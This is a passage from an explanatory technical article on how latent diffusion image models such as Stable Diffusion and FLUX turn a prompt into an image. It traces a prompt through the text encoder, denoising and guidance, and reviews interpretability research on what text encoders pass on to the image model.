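# Explaining latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion: the available methods and their limits

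## How Stable Diffusion turns a prompt into an image

Latent diffusion models are machine-learning systems that generate images, usually from a short written description called the prompt. They start with random noise and remove it in small steps, working on a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Their research group, CompVis at LMU Munich, released Stable Diffusion, the best-known model of this kind, with the companies Runway and Stability AI in August 2022. Anyone can download its code and weights (the numbers a network learns in training), so outside researchers can record and alter what happens inside it, which they cannot do with an image generator that runs only on a company's servers.

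Stable Diffusion uses three networks to produce an image. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, a denoising network removes the noise over dozens of runs, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. When an image comes out wrong, the cause may be any of these networks or the training images.

The prompt "a red cube on a blue sphere" is almost identical to one that CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* gives as an example of what version 1 does badly. The weakness is in compositionality, the model card's term for getting the right properties onto the right objects in the right arrangement. Following the prompt through version 1 stage by stage shows where the colours could end up on the wrong objects.

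### From seven words to 77 vectors

Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of OpenAI networks, one for images and one for text. OpenAI trained the pair to predict whether an image and a piece of text belong together (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). The training set held 400 million image-text pairs, according to *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021).

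Before the encoder runs, a tokenizer lower-cases the prompt, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with an ID number. It also adds a start token at the front and an end token after the prompt. The full sequence always has 77 places. The seven words of the example are common enough to be one token each, so the prompt with its start and end tokens fills nine places, and padding tokens fill the other 68. In Stable Diffusion the padding is the end token repeated, as *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) shows.

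The encoder then turns each of the 77 tokens into a vector of 768 numbers that reflects both the token and its context. Together, these 59,136 numbers form the text embedding, which is the only information about the prompt that the rest of the system receives.

CLIP's training compared images with only one vector per text, the one at the end token, whereas Stable Diffusion uses the full list of vectors. Rombach and colleagues had trained their text encoder jointly with the denoising network, but Stable Diffusion's developers used CLIP's encoder and kept it frozen. If the text embedding already mixes up "red" and "blue", training the denoising network cannot fix the embedding, and at best the network learns to work around the problem.

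### The latent image

A picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values per pixel consists of 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion 1 works on a latent image, an array of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each. This makes 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than in the picture. Each position corresponds roughly to a patch of 8 by 8 pixels.

Stable Diffusion compresses images with an autoencoder, whose encoder turns pixels into a latent image and whose decoder turns a latent image back into pixels. The developers train the autoencoder separately, before the denoising network. Rombach and colleagues compressed images to reduce computation. Most of the information in a digital image describes detail that people barely perceive, and a model that works on pixels has to process all of it. They estimated that training the most powerful pixel models takes 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics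 processor. The compression loses some information, as CompVis acknowledges on the model card.

The encoder is used only in training or when a user edits an existing picture. To make a picture from text alone, Stable Diffusion starts with a latent image of pure noise, consisting of 16,384 random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The seed determines which numbers are drawn.

### Learning to remove noise

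The method of training comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, who applied it to pixels. It needs a supply of spoiled images, and one equation produces them. Written for a latent image:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $z_0$ is the clean latent image of a training picture, $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is an array of random noise of the same size, and $z_t$ is the mixture of the two at step $t$. The steps run from 1, almost clean, to 1,000, almost pure noise. $\bar\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as $t$ rises, so the picture fades while the noise grows. With the noise schedule that CompVis publishes, the mixture at step 500 is about $0.53\,z_0 + 0.85\,\epsilon$. If one of the 16,384 numbers in the clean latent image is 0.8 and the noise there is −1.0, the mixture is 0.53 × 0.8 − 0.85, or about −0.43.

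The denoising network receives the mixture, the step number and the text embedding of the picture's caption. It has to say what the noise was. Training pushes down its average squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

In this formula, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction, $\theta$ (theta) stands for its weights and $c$ for the text embedding. The double bars mean squaring the error at every number in the array and adding up the squares. The $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over training pictures, random noise and random steps. The loss has no term for cubes, colours or "on". Anything the network learns about them comes from using captions to predict which part of a noisy array is noise.

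A prediction of the noise also implies a prediction of the finished picture. Suppose the network predicts −0.9 where the true noise was −1.0. Solving the noising equation for $z_0$ gives (−0.43 + 0.85 × 0.9) / 0.53, or about 0.63, against a true value of 0.8. Repeating this calculation over the whole array gives a provisional clean image at any step, which can be decoded and viewed.

Generation runs the process backwards. In the version of Ho and colleagues, each step computes a slightly cleaner array from the current one:

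$$z_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(z_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\right) + \sigma_t\, n$$

Each step $t$ has its own $\alpha_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to step $t$. The bracket subtracts a small share of the predicted noise, the factor in front restores the scale, and $\sigma_t n$ adds fresh noise of size $\sigma_t$. Ho and colleagues took all 1,000 steps. Stable Diffusion's users choose among faster methods, called schedulers, that take fewer, larger steps. The code walk-through in Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* uses 30, and CompVis used 50 in its evaluation. After the last step, the decoder runs once and turns the 64 by 64 array into an image of 512 by 512 pixels.

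The network uses the same weights at every step, from those that set the rough layout to those that sharpen edges. The step number is the only input that indicates the noise level. With the same seed, prompt and settings, the system produces the same image each time. Experimenters rely on this so that they can change one thing inside the system and attribute any difference in the image to that change.

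### Attention, and how the prompt gets in

The denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1 is a U-Net. Its layers shrink the array in stages to a small, information-dense bottleneck and then enlarge it again. Skip connections carry fine detail directly from the shrinking layers to the enlarging ones. Most of the layers are convolutions, which compute each new value from a small neighbourhood of values. The text embedding enters through attention layers between the convolutions.

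Attention is a way for one set of vectors to collect information from another. Each vector on the receiving side produces a query, and each vector on the supplying side produces a key and a value. All three are products of the vector with matrices that the network learned in training. The strength of the match between a query and a key decides how much of the corresponding value the receiver takes over. Rombach and colleagues write it as

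$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the tables of queries, keys and values, $QK^T$ is the table of all match scores, and $d$ is the length of a query; dividing by its square root keeps the scores moderate. The softmax function turns the scores of each receiver into positive weights that add up to 1.

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same set of vectors. This lets the positions of the latent image exchange information, so that the left edge of a cube can match the right. In cross-attention, the queries come from the positions of the latent image, and the keys and values come from the text embedding. In a simplified example with only three tokens, a position where the cube will be might have scores of 2 for "red", 1 for "cube" and 0 for "blue". The softmax turns these into weights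 of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first numbers in the three tokens' value vectors are 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the first number in the position's result is 0.67 + 0.12 − 0.09, or 0.70. The real model uses 77 tokens, including padding, and repeats the calculation at every step in many layers, with several parallel copies (attention heads) per layer.

Each position has an attention weight for every token, so one family of explanation methods overlays the weights for a token such as "red" on the picture as a heat map. A weight measures how much a position draws from a token. It does not show what the token's value vector contains, which may include information from neighbouring tokens in the prompt, or how later layers use what the position receives.

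### Guidance

A network that merely follows its training tends to take the prompt lightly. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a cheap way to strengthen it. During part of the training the developers blank out the caption at random (CompVis did so for 10% of examples in versions 1.3 and 1.4), and the network thereby learns to predict noise without a prompt as well as with one. At generation time it makes both predictions at each step, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

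$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the empty prompt, $s$ for the guidance scale and $\hat\epsilon$ for the noise estimate that the sampler uses. Suppose the prediction at one place in the array is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At a scale of 7.5, a common setting, the guided value is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. A scale of 1 would give 0.30, the prediction with the prompt, and a scale of 0 would give 0.20, the prediction without it. Where the two predictions are equal, guidance has no effect at any scale.

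Ho and Salimans write the rule as $(1+w)$ times the prediction with the prompt minus $w$ times the prediction without it. Their weight $w$ equals $s - 1$, so Stable Diffusion's $s = 7.5$ corresponds to $w = 6.5$. Raising the weight improves individual images but reduces the variety among them.

If both predictions were exact, the bracketed difference would point, up to sign and scale, in the direction that makes the prompt more probable given the noisy image, as a classifier's gradient would. But Ho and Salimans caution that the difference between two learned predictions is in general not the gradient of any classifier.

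An explanation of an image has to account for guidance. The sampler uses the guided value of 0.95, which lies far outside both of the predictions it came from, so explaining only the prediction with the prompt doesn't fully explain the value the sampler uses. Guidance can turn a small influence of the word "red" on that prediction into a large influence on the image.

### What later models changed

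The overall process has stayed the same since 2022, but nearly every component has changed. Stable Diffusion 2 moved to OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. SDXL, released in July 2023, has a larger U-Net, two text encoders and a native resolution of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Stable Diffusion 3 made a larger change in 2024, replacing the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, a network built almost entirely from attention layers. FLUX.1, from Black Forest Labs, followed in August of that year.

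| Model | Denoising network | Text encoders | What the network predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 (2022) | U-Net | CLIP | noise |
| SDXL (2023) | larger U-Net | two of the CLIP type | noise |
| Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 (2024) | transformer | two of the CLIP type, and T5 | velocity |
| FLUX.1 (2024) | transformer | CLIP and T5 | velocity |
| FLUX.2 (2025) | transformer | a vision-language model | velocity |

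Black Forest Labs never published a technical description of FLUX.1. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025), the fullest account, is an unofficial reconstruction of the design from the public source code. The latent image has 16 numbers per position instead of Stable Diffusion 1's four, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels is compressed 12-fold, much less than in the older model. The transformer groups the positions into two-by-two blocks and treats each block as one image token. This gives 1,024 image tokens, alongside up to 512 text tokens from T5, a language model that Google trained on text alone.

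The text and image tokens then go through attention together as a single sequence. In Stable Diffusion 1, information passes only from the text to the image, and the text embedding stays the same in every layer. In FLUX.1, the image tokens also change the text tokens, so by the middle of the network the vector at the position of "red" may contain a good deal of information about the half-finished image. CLIP now only condenses the whole prompt into one vector, which the network adds to its encoding of the step number. The prompt therefore affects the image through a second route that attention maps do not show. FLUX.1 also takes the guidance strength as an input, which removes the subtraction of two predictions that an investigator can inspect in Stable Diffusion 1.

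The training target changed as well, from noise to velocity. In flow matching (FLUX.1 uses a form called rectified flow), the noisy array is a point on the straight line between noise and picture:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,z, \qquad v = z - \epsilon$$

Time is reversed here, with $t=0$ for pure noise and $t=1$ for the clean latent image $z$, and the network learns to predict the velocity $v$, which is the clean latent minus the noise. With the earlier numbers, noise of −1.0 and a clean value of 0.8, the velocity is 1.8 and the halfway point is −0.1. Adding half the velocity to the halfway point gives the clean value (−0.1 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.8), and subtracting half gives the noise (−0.1 − 0.5 × 1.8 = −1.0). A velocity prediction therefore contains the same information as a noise prediction, and methods that need a provisional clean image still work with little change. Methods that rely on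 the U-Net's bottleneck have no obvious counterpart, since the transformer has no bottleneck.

The first FLUX.2 models, which Black Forest Labs released in November 2025, keep the latent image, the transformer and flow matching, but take the text embedding from a large model trained on both text and images. More generally, image models have continued to work in a latent space as transformers have replaced U-Nets. Hugging Face's *Quickstart* for Diffusers, a widely used library for running open image models, describes a typical model as a U-Net or diffusion transformer that works on latents, and an autoencoder that then decodes them. This is the library's usual design, and the leading open models of late 2026 may not all follow it.

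### What counts as an explanation

Suppose Stable Diffusion 1 has generated an image of a blue cube on a blue sphere. People may want different explanations of it. A user wants to know why this image, generated from this seed, has a blue cube. A researcher may want to know how the model attaches colours to objects in general. An engineer who hopes to fix the fault needs to know which component causes it. Someone concerned about the data, perhaps an artist, will ask which training images led the model to draw cubes this way.

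*Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability* (Lakhani, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, uses the standard distinction between local explanations, which concern a specific output, and global explanations, which concern patterns across the whole model. Many local explanations may add up to a global pattern, but a component that matters on average may have played no part in generating a particular image, such as one of a blue cube.

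A purely general explanation can still be useful. *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) is an interactive web page that takes non-experts through the stages of Stable Diffusion. It has a slider for guidance scales of 0, 1, 7 and 20, and shows side-by-side runs of prompts that differ in a few words. In a study, 56 people with little knowledge of AI used both the page and a popular blog post, and 44 preferred the page. On a five-point scale, they rated the page 4.29 for explaining guidance and the blog post 2.91. These ratings measure how much people felt they had learned. The only quiz was an easy check that they had used the tools, so the study doesn't show how well they could predict what the model would do with a new prompt.

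The evidence for claims about the inside of the model comes in three grades.

The weakest kind of evidence is a visible pattern. For example, a heat map of the attention weights for "red" might cover the sphere instead of the cube, or the activations (the numbers a layer holds while it runs) might form separate clusters for red and blue objects. Such a pattern suggests where to look, but it may have little to do with how the model produced the image. People are also good at finding patterns that fit what they expect, so a few well-chosen examples prove very little.

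A readout requires training a probe, a small model that predicts some property from the activations, and testing it on images that were not used in training. If a probe can predict the cube's final colour from the activations at step 10, the information is present at step 10. The denoising network may not use it, however, because a layer can carry information that no later layer uses. A powerful probe may even compute the answer itself from information that the network never combined.

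The strongest evidence comes from an intervention that changes the image. The researcher keeps the seed and prompt fixed, replaces or shifts certain activations, and generates the image again. If the blue cube turns red and nothing else changes, those activations had a causal role in its colour. Almost any large enough disturbance alters an image, so as a control, a random change of the same size should not turn the cube red. An intervention can also push the network into a state it never reaches by itself. The result then shows what the network can do, which may differ from what it did when it generated the blue cube.

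The strength of the evidence does not depend on whether the question is about one image or the whole model. For example, researchers may have strong evidence from an intervention for a single image, but only visible patterns for the model in general.

### Where the research has gone

Lakhani and colleagues searched four databases and an AI research assistant in March 2025 for studies of how diffusion models work, in any field of application. The search returned 1,489 records. Screening left 64 studies, and the reviewers added 17 by following citations, for a total of 81. About a fifth were preprints.

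Of the 81 studies, 73 deal with image generation or text-to-image models, and the other eight are spread over fields such as robotics, audio and neuroscience. The largest group by theme, with 35 studies, is what the reviewers call latent space analysis. Only ten of these examine the compressed latent image, while 20 examine activations inside the U-Net and five examine the noisy images of models that work on pixels. Another 16 studies are about attribution, with ten tracing an image to the prompt or another input and five tracing it to training data. A further 14 or 15 examine how denoising progresses over time (the abstract gives one figure, and the percentages in the text imply the other), and seven consider outputs as a whole.

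The reviewers also separate methods that analyse a finished model from attempts to build a more transparent one. They count 65 studies of the first kind and 17 of the second, which is one more than the total of 81. The subgroups in their chart add up to 64 and 17, so the 65 is probably an error. Either way, roughly four in five studies analyse a finished model.

There are few studies on outputs partly because Lakhani and colleagues excluded work that treats the diffusion model as a black box. That exclusion does not explain why so few studies cover diffusion transformers. Of the 99 architecture entries, 35 are for Stable Diffusion with a U-Net and four are for diffusion transformers, although Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a diffusion transformer, had by then been public for about a year. A study could count under more than one architecture.

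## What the text encoder passes on

If an image generated from "a red cube on a blue sphere" mixes up the two colours, the text encoder may have already mixed them up in the embedding, or the fault may come later. Looking at the embedding's 59,136 numbers doesn't show which, so most of the methods in this section generate an image from one part of the embedding, or from a version taken before the encoder has finished, and check what appears.

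### Why CLIP's end token matters

In CLIP's text encoder, each token can draw on itself and the tokens before it, but not on those after it. In the example, the vector for "red" cannot contain anything about the cube, because "cube" comes later. The end token comes after every word, and its vector is the one that CLIP's training compared with images. *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) uses these two facts to explain why the end token gathers the meaning of the whole prompt.

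The denoising network relies heavily on the end token. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) describes a test on 3,000 pairs of prompts, in which the words of one prompt were combined with the end token of the other. The end token determined the overall content of the image, especially the shapes, but attributes such as "brown" sometimes still came from the words.

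How well the end token does alone depends on how strict the test is. Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025), in *Padding Tone*, blanked out the rest of the embedding and computed CLIP scores, which are CLIP's own ratings of how well an image matches a text. The end token alone scored 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2, against 0.33 for the full embedding, and 0.30 against 0.34 in SDXL. But CLIP is largely insensitive to word order, so a picture with the colours swapped would score almost as well as a correct one. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, had a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) judge whether each picture matched its prompt. In SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, 62% of the images made from the end token alone matched, against 73% of those made from the full embedding.

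The padding tokens come after the end token, and *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that they can also draw on the prompt in CLIP's encoder. In Stable Diffusion 1, they are extra copies of the end token. In *STEDiff*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a single one of these tokens gave much the same image of a man riding a bicycle as the full prompt. They also found that the later copies drift away from the first, faster for complicated prompts.

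### Looking inside the encoder with the Diffusion Lens

A text encoder is a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector of every token. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, found a way to make the unfinished vectors visible. They run the prompt through the encoder as far as some layer $l$ and take the vectors of all the tokens, padding included. They then apply the final layer normalization, a rescaling that normally follows the last layer, and give the result to the denoising network as if it were the finished text embedding:

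$$I_l = \mathrm{Diff}\big(\mathrm{ln}_f(h^{l})\big)$$

Here $h^l$ is the encoder's state after layer $l$, $\mathrm{ln}_f$ is the final normalization, $\mathrm{Diff}$ is the whole image generation process, and $I_l$ is the resulting image. Without the normalization, the images were meaningless.

The method needs no training, so it avoids the main weakness of a probe, which may learn to compute the answer by itself. Its own weakness is that the denoising network generates images from half-finished embeddings, which it was never trained on. If an object is missing from an image, the embeddings may still contain it in a form that the network cannot use.

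Toker and colleagues applied the lens to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a 24-layer OpenCLIP encoder, and to DeepFloyd, which uses a large T5 model. They generated images from every fourth layer, with four seeds per prompt. Ten human annotators and the vision-language model GPT-4V answered about 66,560 questions, such as whether an object appears in the image or has the right colour, with GPT-4V giving 37% of the answers. The human annotators agreed least about whether one of two objects was present, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This is probably because early layers often produce a blend of both objects.

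The paper wrongly calls DeepFloyd an implementation of latent diffusion. DeepFloyd follows the design of Google's Imagen and denoises pixels. The paper's results on DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5, still matter for latent models, since Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 also use T5. But DeepFloyd denoises with a U-Net, while those two models use diffusion transformers, which might produce different images from the same vectors.

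More complex prompts give correct images only at later layers of the text encoder. In DeepFloyd, prompts for one object began to give correct images between layers 4 and 16, prompts for one coloured object between layers 16 and 20, and prompts for two coloured objects between layers 20 and 24. The image for "A cow" was complete by layer 8, while the image for "A pink snail and an orange donut" was correct only at layer 24. Relations between objects also appear late. For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gave clouds as frosting, and only the last layer gave a cake on a cloud. Toker and colleagues describe the early states as a "bag of concepts", in which the objects are present but their relations are not. These results cover only prompts for which all the final images were correct.

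The two encoders build up their embeddings differently:

- **Colours and objects.** With T5, both colours often appeared before both objects. With CLIP, the objects came first.
- **Grammar.** In many captions, one noun depends grammatically on another, as "fruit" does on "bowl" in "a bowl of fruit". With T5, the governing noun appeared at an earlier layer in about 51% of prompts, wherever it stood in the sentence, and the dependent noun did so in about 35%. With CLIP, the noun that came first in the sentence tended to appear first (55% to 58%), whatever its grammatical role. There were only 40 prompts in each group, so the exact percentages are rough.
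- **Rare animals.** Common animals such as the kangaroo appeared by about layer 8, and rare ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly near the top. With T5, a rare animal began as a generic animal, became a mammal, and then became the right species. With CLIP, the first recognisable image already looked much like the final animal.

For prompts with one coloured object or a simple relation, about 80% of the failed cases had a correct image at some earlier layer, so later layers had spoiled something that earlier ones had right. With two coloured objects, early success was less common, and Toker and colleagues distinguish two patterns. For "A green cat and a blue rocket", the cat and the rocket each appeared correctly at some layer, but the final image failed to combine them. For "A black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer. The second pattern, in which at least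 one object never came out right, accounted for about 70% of the failures in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 40% in DeepFloyd.

Toker and colleagues suggest that the encoder is biased towards black bears. The lens cannot confirm this, because the same denoising network generated all the images and may have the bias itself.

### Which tokens hold the meaning

Later work took the finished embedding apart with patching, which means replacing a vector with one from another run. The researcher encodes the prompt, which gives vectors $h_1, \dots, h_N$, and separately encodes a sequence made only of padding tokens, which gives $p_1, \dots, p_N$. For a chosen set of tokens $S$, the mixed embedding is

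$$\tilde t_i = \begin{cases} h_i & \text{if } i \in S \\ p_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An image generated from this mixture shows what the denoising network can get from the tokens in $S$ alone.

*Padding Tone* applied this to padding in six models, with 500 prompts and ten seeds each. In Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, which all use frozen text encoders, the padding contributed almost nothing. The words alone scored as well as the full embedding, and the padding alone scored hardly better than an empty prompt.

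The other two models are the original latent diffusion model of Rombach and colleagues and LLaMA-UNet, which connects the language model LLaMA to a U-Net. The training of both text encoders included generating images, and in both models the padding held a good deal of the prompt's meaning. In LLaMA-UNet, images generated from the padding matched the prompt better than images generated from the words. Most of the padding's meaning was in the tokens closest to the prompt. The first fifth of the padding tokens had a CLIP score of 0.30, the second 0.23 and the third 0.17.

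CLIP's padding tokens can contain information from the prompt, but the denoising networks of Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL apparently do not use this information. *Padding Tone* did not cover Stable Diffusion 1, which uses end tokens as padding, so its results may not apply to that model.

In a diffusion transformer, the text tokens keep changing after the encoder has finished, so padding that starts out with no information about the prompt can gain some later. To test this, Toker, Galil and colleagues repeated the replacement before every attention block at every denoising step. From the padding alone, FLUX.1 produced images with a CLIP score of 0.22, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt and 0.10 for padding never exposed to a prompt. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the image made from the padding was cozy but otherwise matched the prompt poorly. The words seem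 to supply most of the content, and the padding some of the look. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) reports that padding in a diffusion transformer can also absorb information from a user's reference picture.

Kaplan and colleagues used patching on individual words and fixed expressions, which they call lexical items. Their main results are for FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1. T5 splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produces a pelican when the other tokens are blank. Across 3,891 items, 89% had at least one token that was enough to produce the item, and these items usually had only one or two such tokens. In SDXL-Turbo, 55% of the items had no such token, which fits with CLIP's tendency to collect meaning in the end token.

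The remaining tokens are mostly unnecessary. When Kaplan and colleagues removed them from 339 prompts, the share of images that matched the prompt rose from 83.5% to 87.0%. They correctly describe this as 21% fewer failures, but the difference is about 12 prompts. The same vision-language model chose which tokens to keep and judged the results.

The text encoder mostly keeps the items in a prompt separate. In "a green dog", the token for "dog" contained no visible trace of green. Among 15,950 pairs of items, one item showed up in the image of the other in about 11% of cases, and only if the encoder had processed them together. So for "a red cube on a blue sphere", the vector for "cube" in FLUX.1 may well contain no colour information, in which case the denoising network has to determine which object is red.

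When items do influence each other, the model can misread the prompt. In "bats fly around a baseball stadium", the word "bats" picks up the meaning of baseball bats. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts that models are known to get wrong in this way. In 93% of cases, the ambiguous word already had the wrong meaning in the embedding, whereas encoding it with only its own modifiers ("bats fly") gave the right one. When they patched this clean embedding of the word into the full prompt, misreadings fell from 94% to 14% in FLUX.1 Schnell and from 79% to 20% in the slower FLUX.1 Dev. The test set consists of known problem cases, so little can be inferred from these rates about ordinary prompts, but the repair is strong evidence that the error starts in the encoder.

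### Explaining a concept with other words

Patching locates a concept in the embedding but does not describe it. Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, describe a concept by finding a mixture of other words that produces the same images. Their method, Conceptor, starts with 100 images that Stable Diffusion generates for the concept. It then looks for an artificial token, called a pseudo-token, that could replace the concept's name in the prompt:

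$$w^{*} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, w_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

Each $w_i$ is the encoder's vector for a vocabulary token before any processing, and a small network sets the weights $\alpha_i$. Training adjusts this network to minimize the squared error of the denoising network's noise predictions on the 100 images when the prompt contains the pseudo-token. The diffusion model was trained with the same squared error. A second term in the loss keeps the full sum close to the sum over the 50 tokens with the largest weights, so that the explanation is a list of 50 words with weights.

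Some of these lists are informative. In the first version of *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (2023), the concept "president" consisted largely of particular people, such as Obama and Biden. A user could learn from such a list why a general word keeps producing the same few faces. Chefer and colleagues also found concepts that rely on the styles of famous artists, and others that combine several meanings of one word.

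The pseudo-token passes through both the encoder and the denoising network, so Conceptor explains the two together and cannot attribute an association to either one alone. It also shows only that a mixture of words is enough to reproduce the images. Stable Diffusion may not combine those words when it processes "president", and a different list of words might work as well.

### How much of the context does the image need?

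T5 and the language models that have replaced it produce vectors that reflect the grammar and meaning of the whole prompt. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, tested whether image models need this by removing it. They replace the vector of each token $w$ with an average over sentences that have nothing to do with the prompt:

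$$\bar e(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} E(s)_w$$

$E(s)_w$ is the vector that the encoder produces for $w$ in sentence $s$. Averaging these vectors over $D$ removes what comes from the words around $w$ and leaves what all the sentences in $D$ have in common. The three versions of the embedding differ only in which sentences $D$ contains.

- **Bag of tokens.** Any sentence with the token counts. The result holds the token's general meaning, but "housework" and "workhouse" become indistinguishable, because both consist of "house" and "work".
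- **Bag of words.** For a word that the tokenizer splits, only sentences with that same word count. This repairs "housework", but "a white box on a black box" still has the same vectors as "a black box on a white box".
- **Bag of position-tagged words.** The word must also stand at the same position as in the prompt. Text encoders leave a clear trace of position in each vector, and the average preserves it.

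For the prompt about the red cube, the last version amounts to a numbered list, with "red" in second place, "cube" in third, and so on. The vector for "cube" does not depend on the word "red". The unused places hold the embedding of an empty prompt. Most of the sentences came from two collections of image captions, and the language model Claude wrote extra ones for rare tokens and words split into several tokens.

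Spingarn and colleagues generated images from the full and the contextless embeddings with Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein, a small FLUX.2 model with the language model Qwen3 as its encoder. The prompts came from DrawBench and GenEval, two sets that test things like counting, colours and positions, and from the captions of MS-COCO, a large photo collection. The vision-language model Gemma-3 compared each pair of images without knowing which was which. It first decided whether one of them matched the prompt significantly better, and if so, which. The non-inferiority rate is the share of pairs in which it did not prefer the image from the full embedding. For position-tagged words, Gemma-3's verdicts add up to these rates:

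| Model | DrawBench | GenEval | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 62.7% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 55.9% | 73.7% | 64.9% |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 54.0% | 66.9% | 66.5% |

The bag of tokens reached 31% to 55%, and the bag of words 41% to 69%. In a smaller study, 25 people compared images for 30 DrawBench prompts. They saw no significant difference for 63% of the prompts. They preferred the full embedding for 20% and position-tagged words for 16%.

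Spingarn and colleagues conclude that position-tagged words perform on par with the full embedding, which slightly overstates their results. When the same comparisons are scored for the full embedding instead, its non-inferiority rates are 72% to 97%. Gemma-3 was also instructed to count two equally poor images as a tie, so a task that the image model fails with either embedding raises the rate.

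GenEval's own scoring, which checks for the requested objects, colours and positions, separates the models more clearly. FLUX.1 scored 70.4 with the full embedding and 70.7 without context. Stable Diffusion 3 went from 66.0 to 63.9. FLUX.2 fell from 82.3 to 71.3, and from 92.7 to 58.9 on prompts for just two objects. On attribute binding, the category closest to the red cube and the blue sphere, FLUX.1 did not drop (54.8 and 55.1), while FLUX.2 fell from 66.8 to 49.5. So the claim holds well for FLUX.1, fairly well for Stable Diffusion 3, and only partly for FLUX.2, which is the newest of the three and scores highest with full embeddings.

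All three models did badly when the prompt asked for written text in the image, with non-inferiority rates of 27% for Stable Diffusion 3, 37% for FLUX.1 and 24% for FLUX.2. Spingarn and colleagues link this to quotation marks. A word normally gets a different vector when it is in quotation marks, and this difference, which the averaging removes, seems to indicate that the word should appear as lettering.

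Long prompts were also harder. On DPG-Bench, a set of detailed scene descriptions, the rates were 47.2%, 57.0% and 41.5% in the same order. The paper reports that these prompts average 408 words, but *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a count of 82 tokens per prompt. The two figures can't both be right, since every word takes at least one token.

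The older models failed with position-tagged words. On DrawBench, the non-inferiority rate was 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4% for SDXL, and the images were unrelated to the prompts. Spingarn and colleagues attribute this to the U-Net, which they think depends on the encoder to interpret the sentence.

Another possible cause is the type of text encoder. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL use only CLIP-type encoders, which collect information about the prompt in the end token. An end token encoded without context contains nothing about the prompt, so removing context takes away most of what these models normally use, whatever their denoising network can do. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, T5 still supplies the individual words.

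A further experiment by Spingarn and colleagues partly separates the two explanations. They trained a small U-Net and a small diffusion transformer, each with about 30 million parameters, on 10,000 tiny pictures of coloured shapes with captions such as "a red circle left of a blue square". Both used the same frozen T5 encoder. With position-tagged words, the transformer had a non-inferiority rate of 67.6% and the U-Net 26.3%, so the architecture matters even when the encoder is the same. But 26.3% is far above 0.2%, so CLIP's end token may also explain part of the collapse in the full-size models.

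### Do the two sets of findings conflict?

The Diffusion Lens shows that relations between words form in the last layers of the text encoder, and that correct images depend on those layers. Spingarn and colleagues find that images can be correct even when the embedding contains no relations. The results are compatible because both models in the Diffusion Lens study have a U-Net, which has to use the text vectors as they are and so needs the encoder to supply the relations. A diffusion transformer updates the vectors and can go on working out how the words relate, so it can do without relations in the embedding.

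FLUX.1 manages well on contextless vectors, but when it receives an ordinary embedding, the context in it can still affect the image. In the experiment with the baseball bats, FLUX.1 followed the misleading context that T5 had put into the word, and its images changed when Kaplan and colleagues removed that context. T5 can also merge several items into one token, and the denoising network can use the result, as in the circuit for spatial relations that a later section describes.

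### From the embedding to the image

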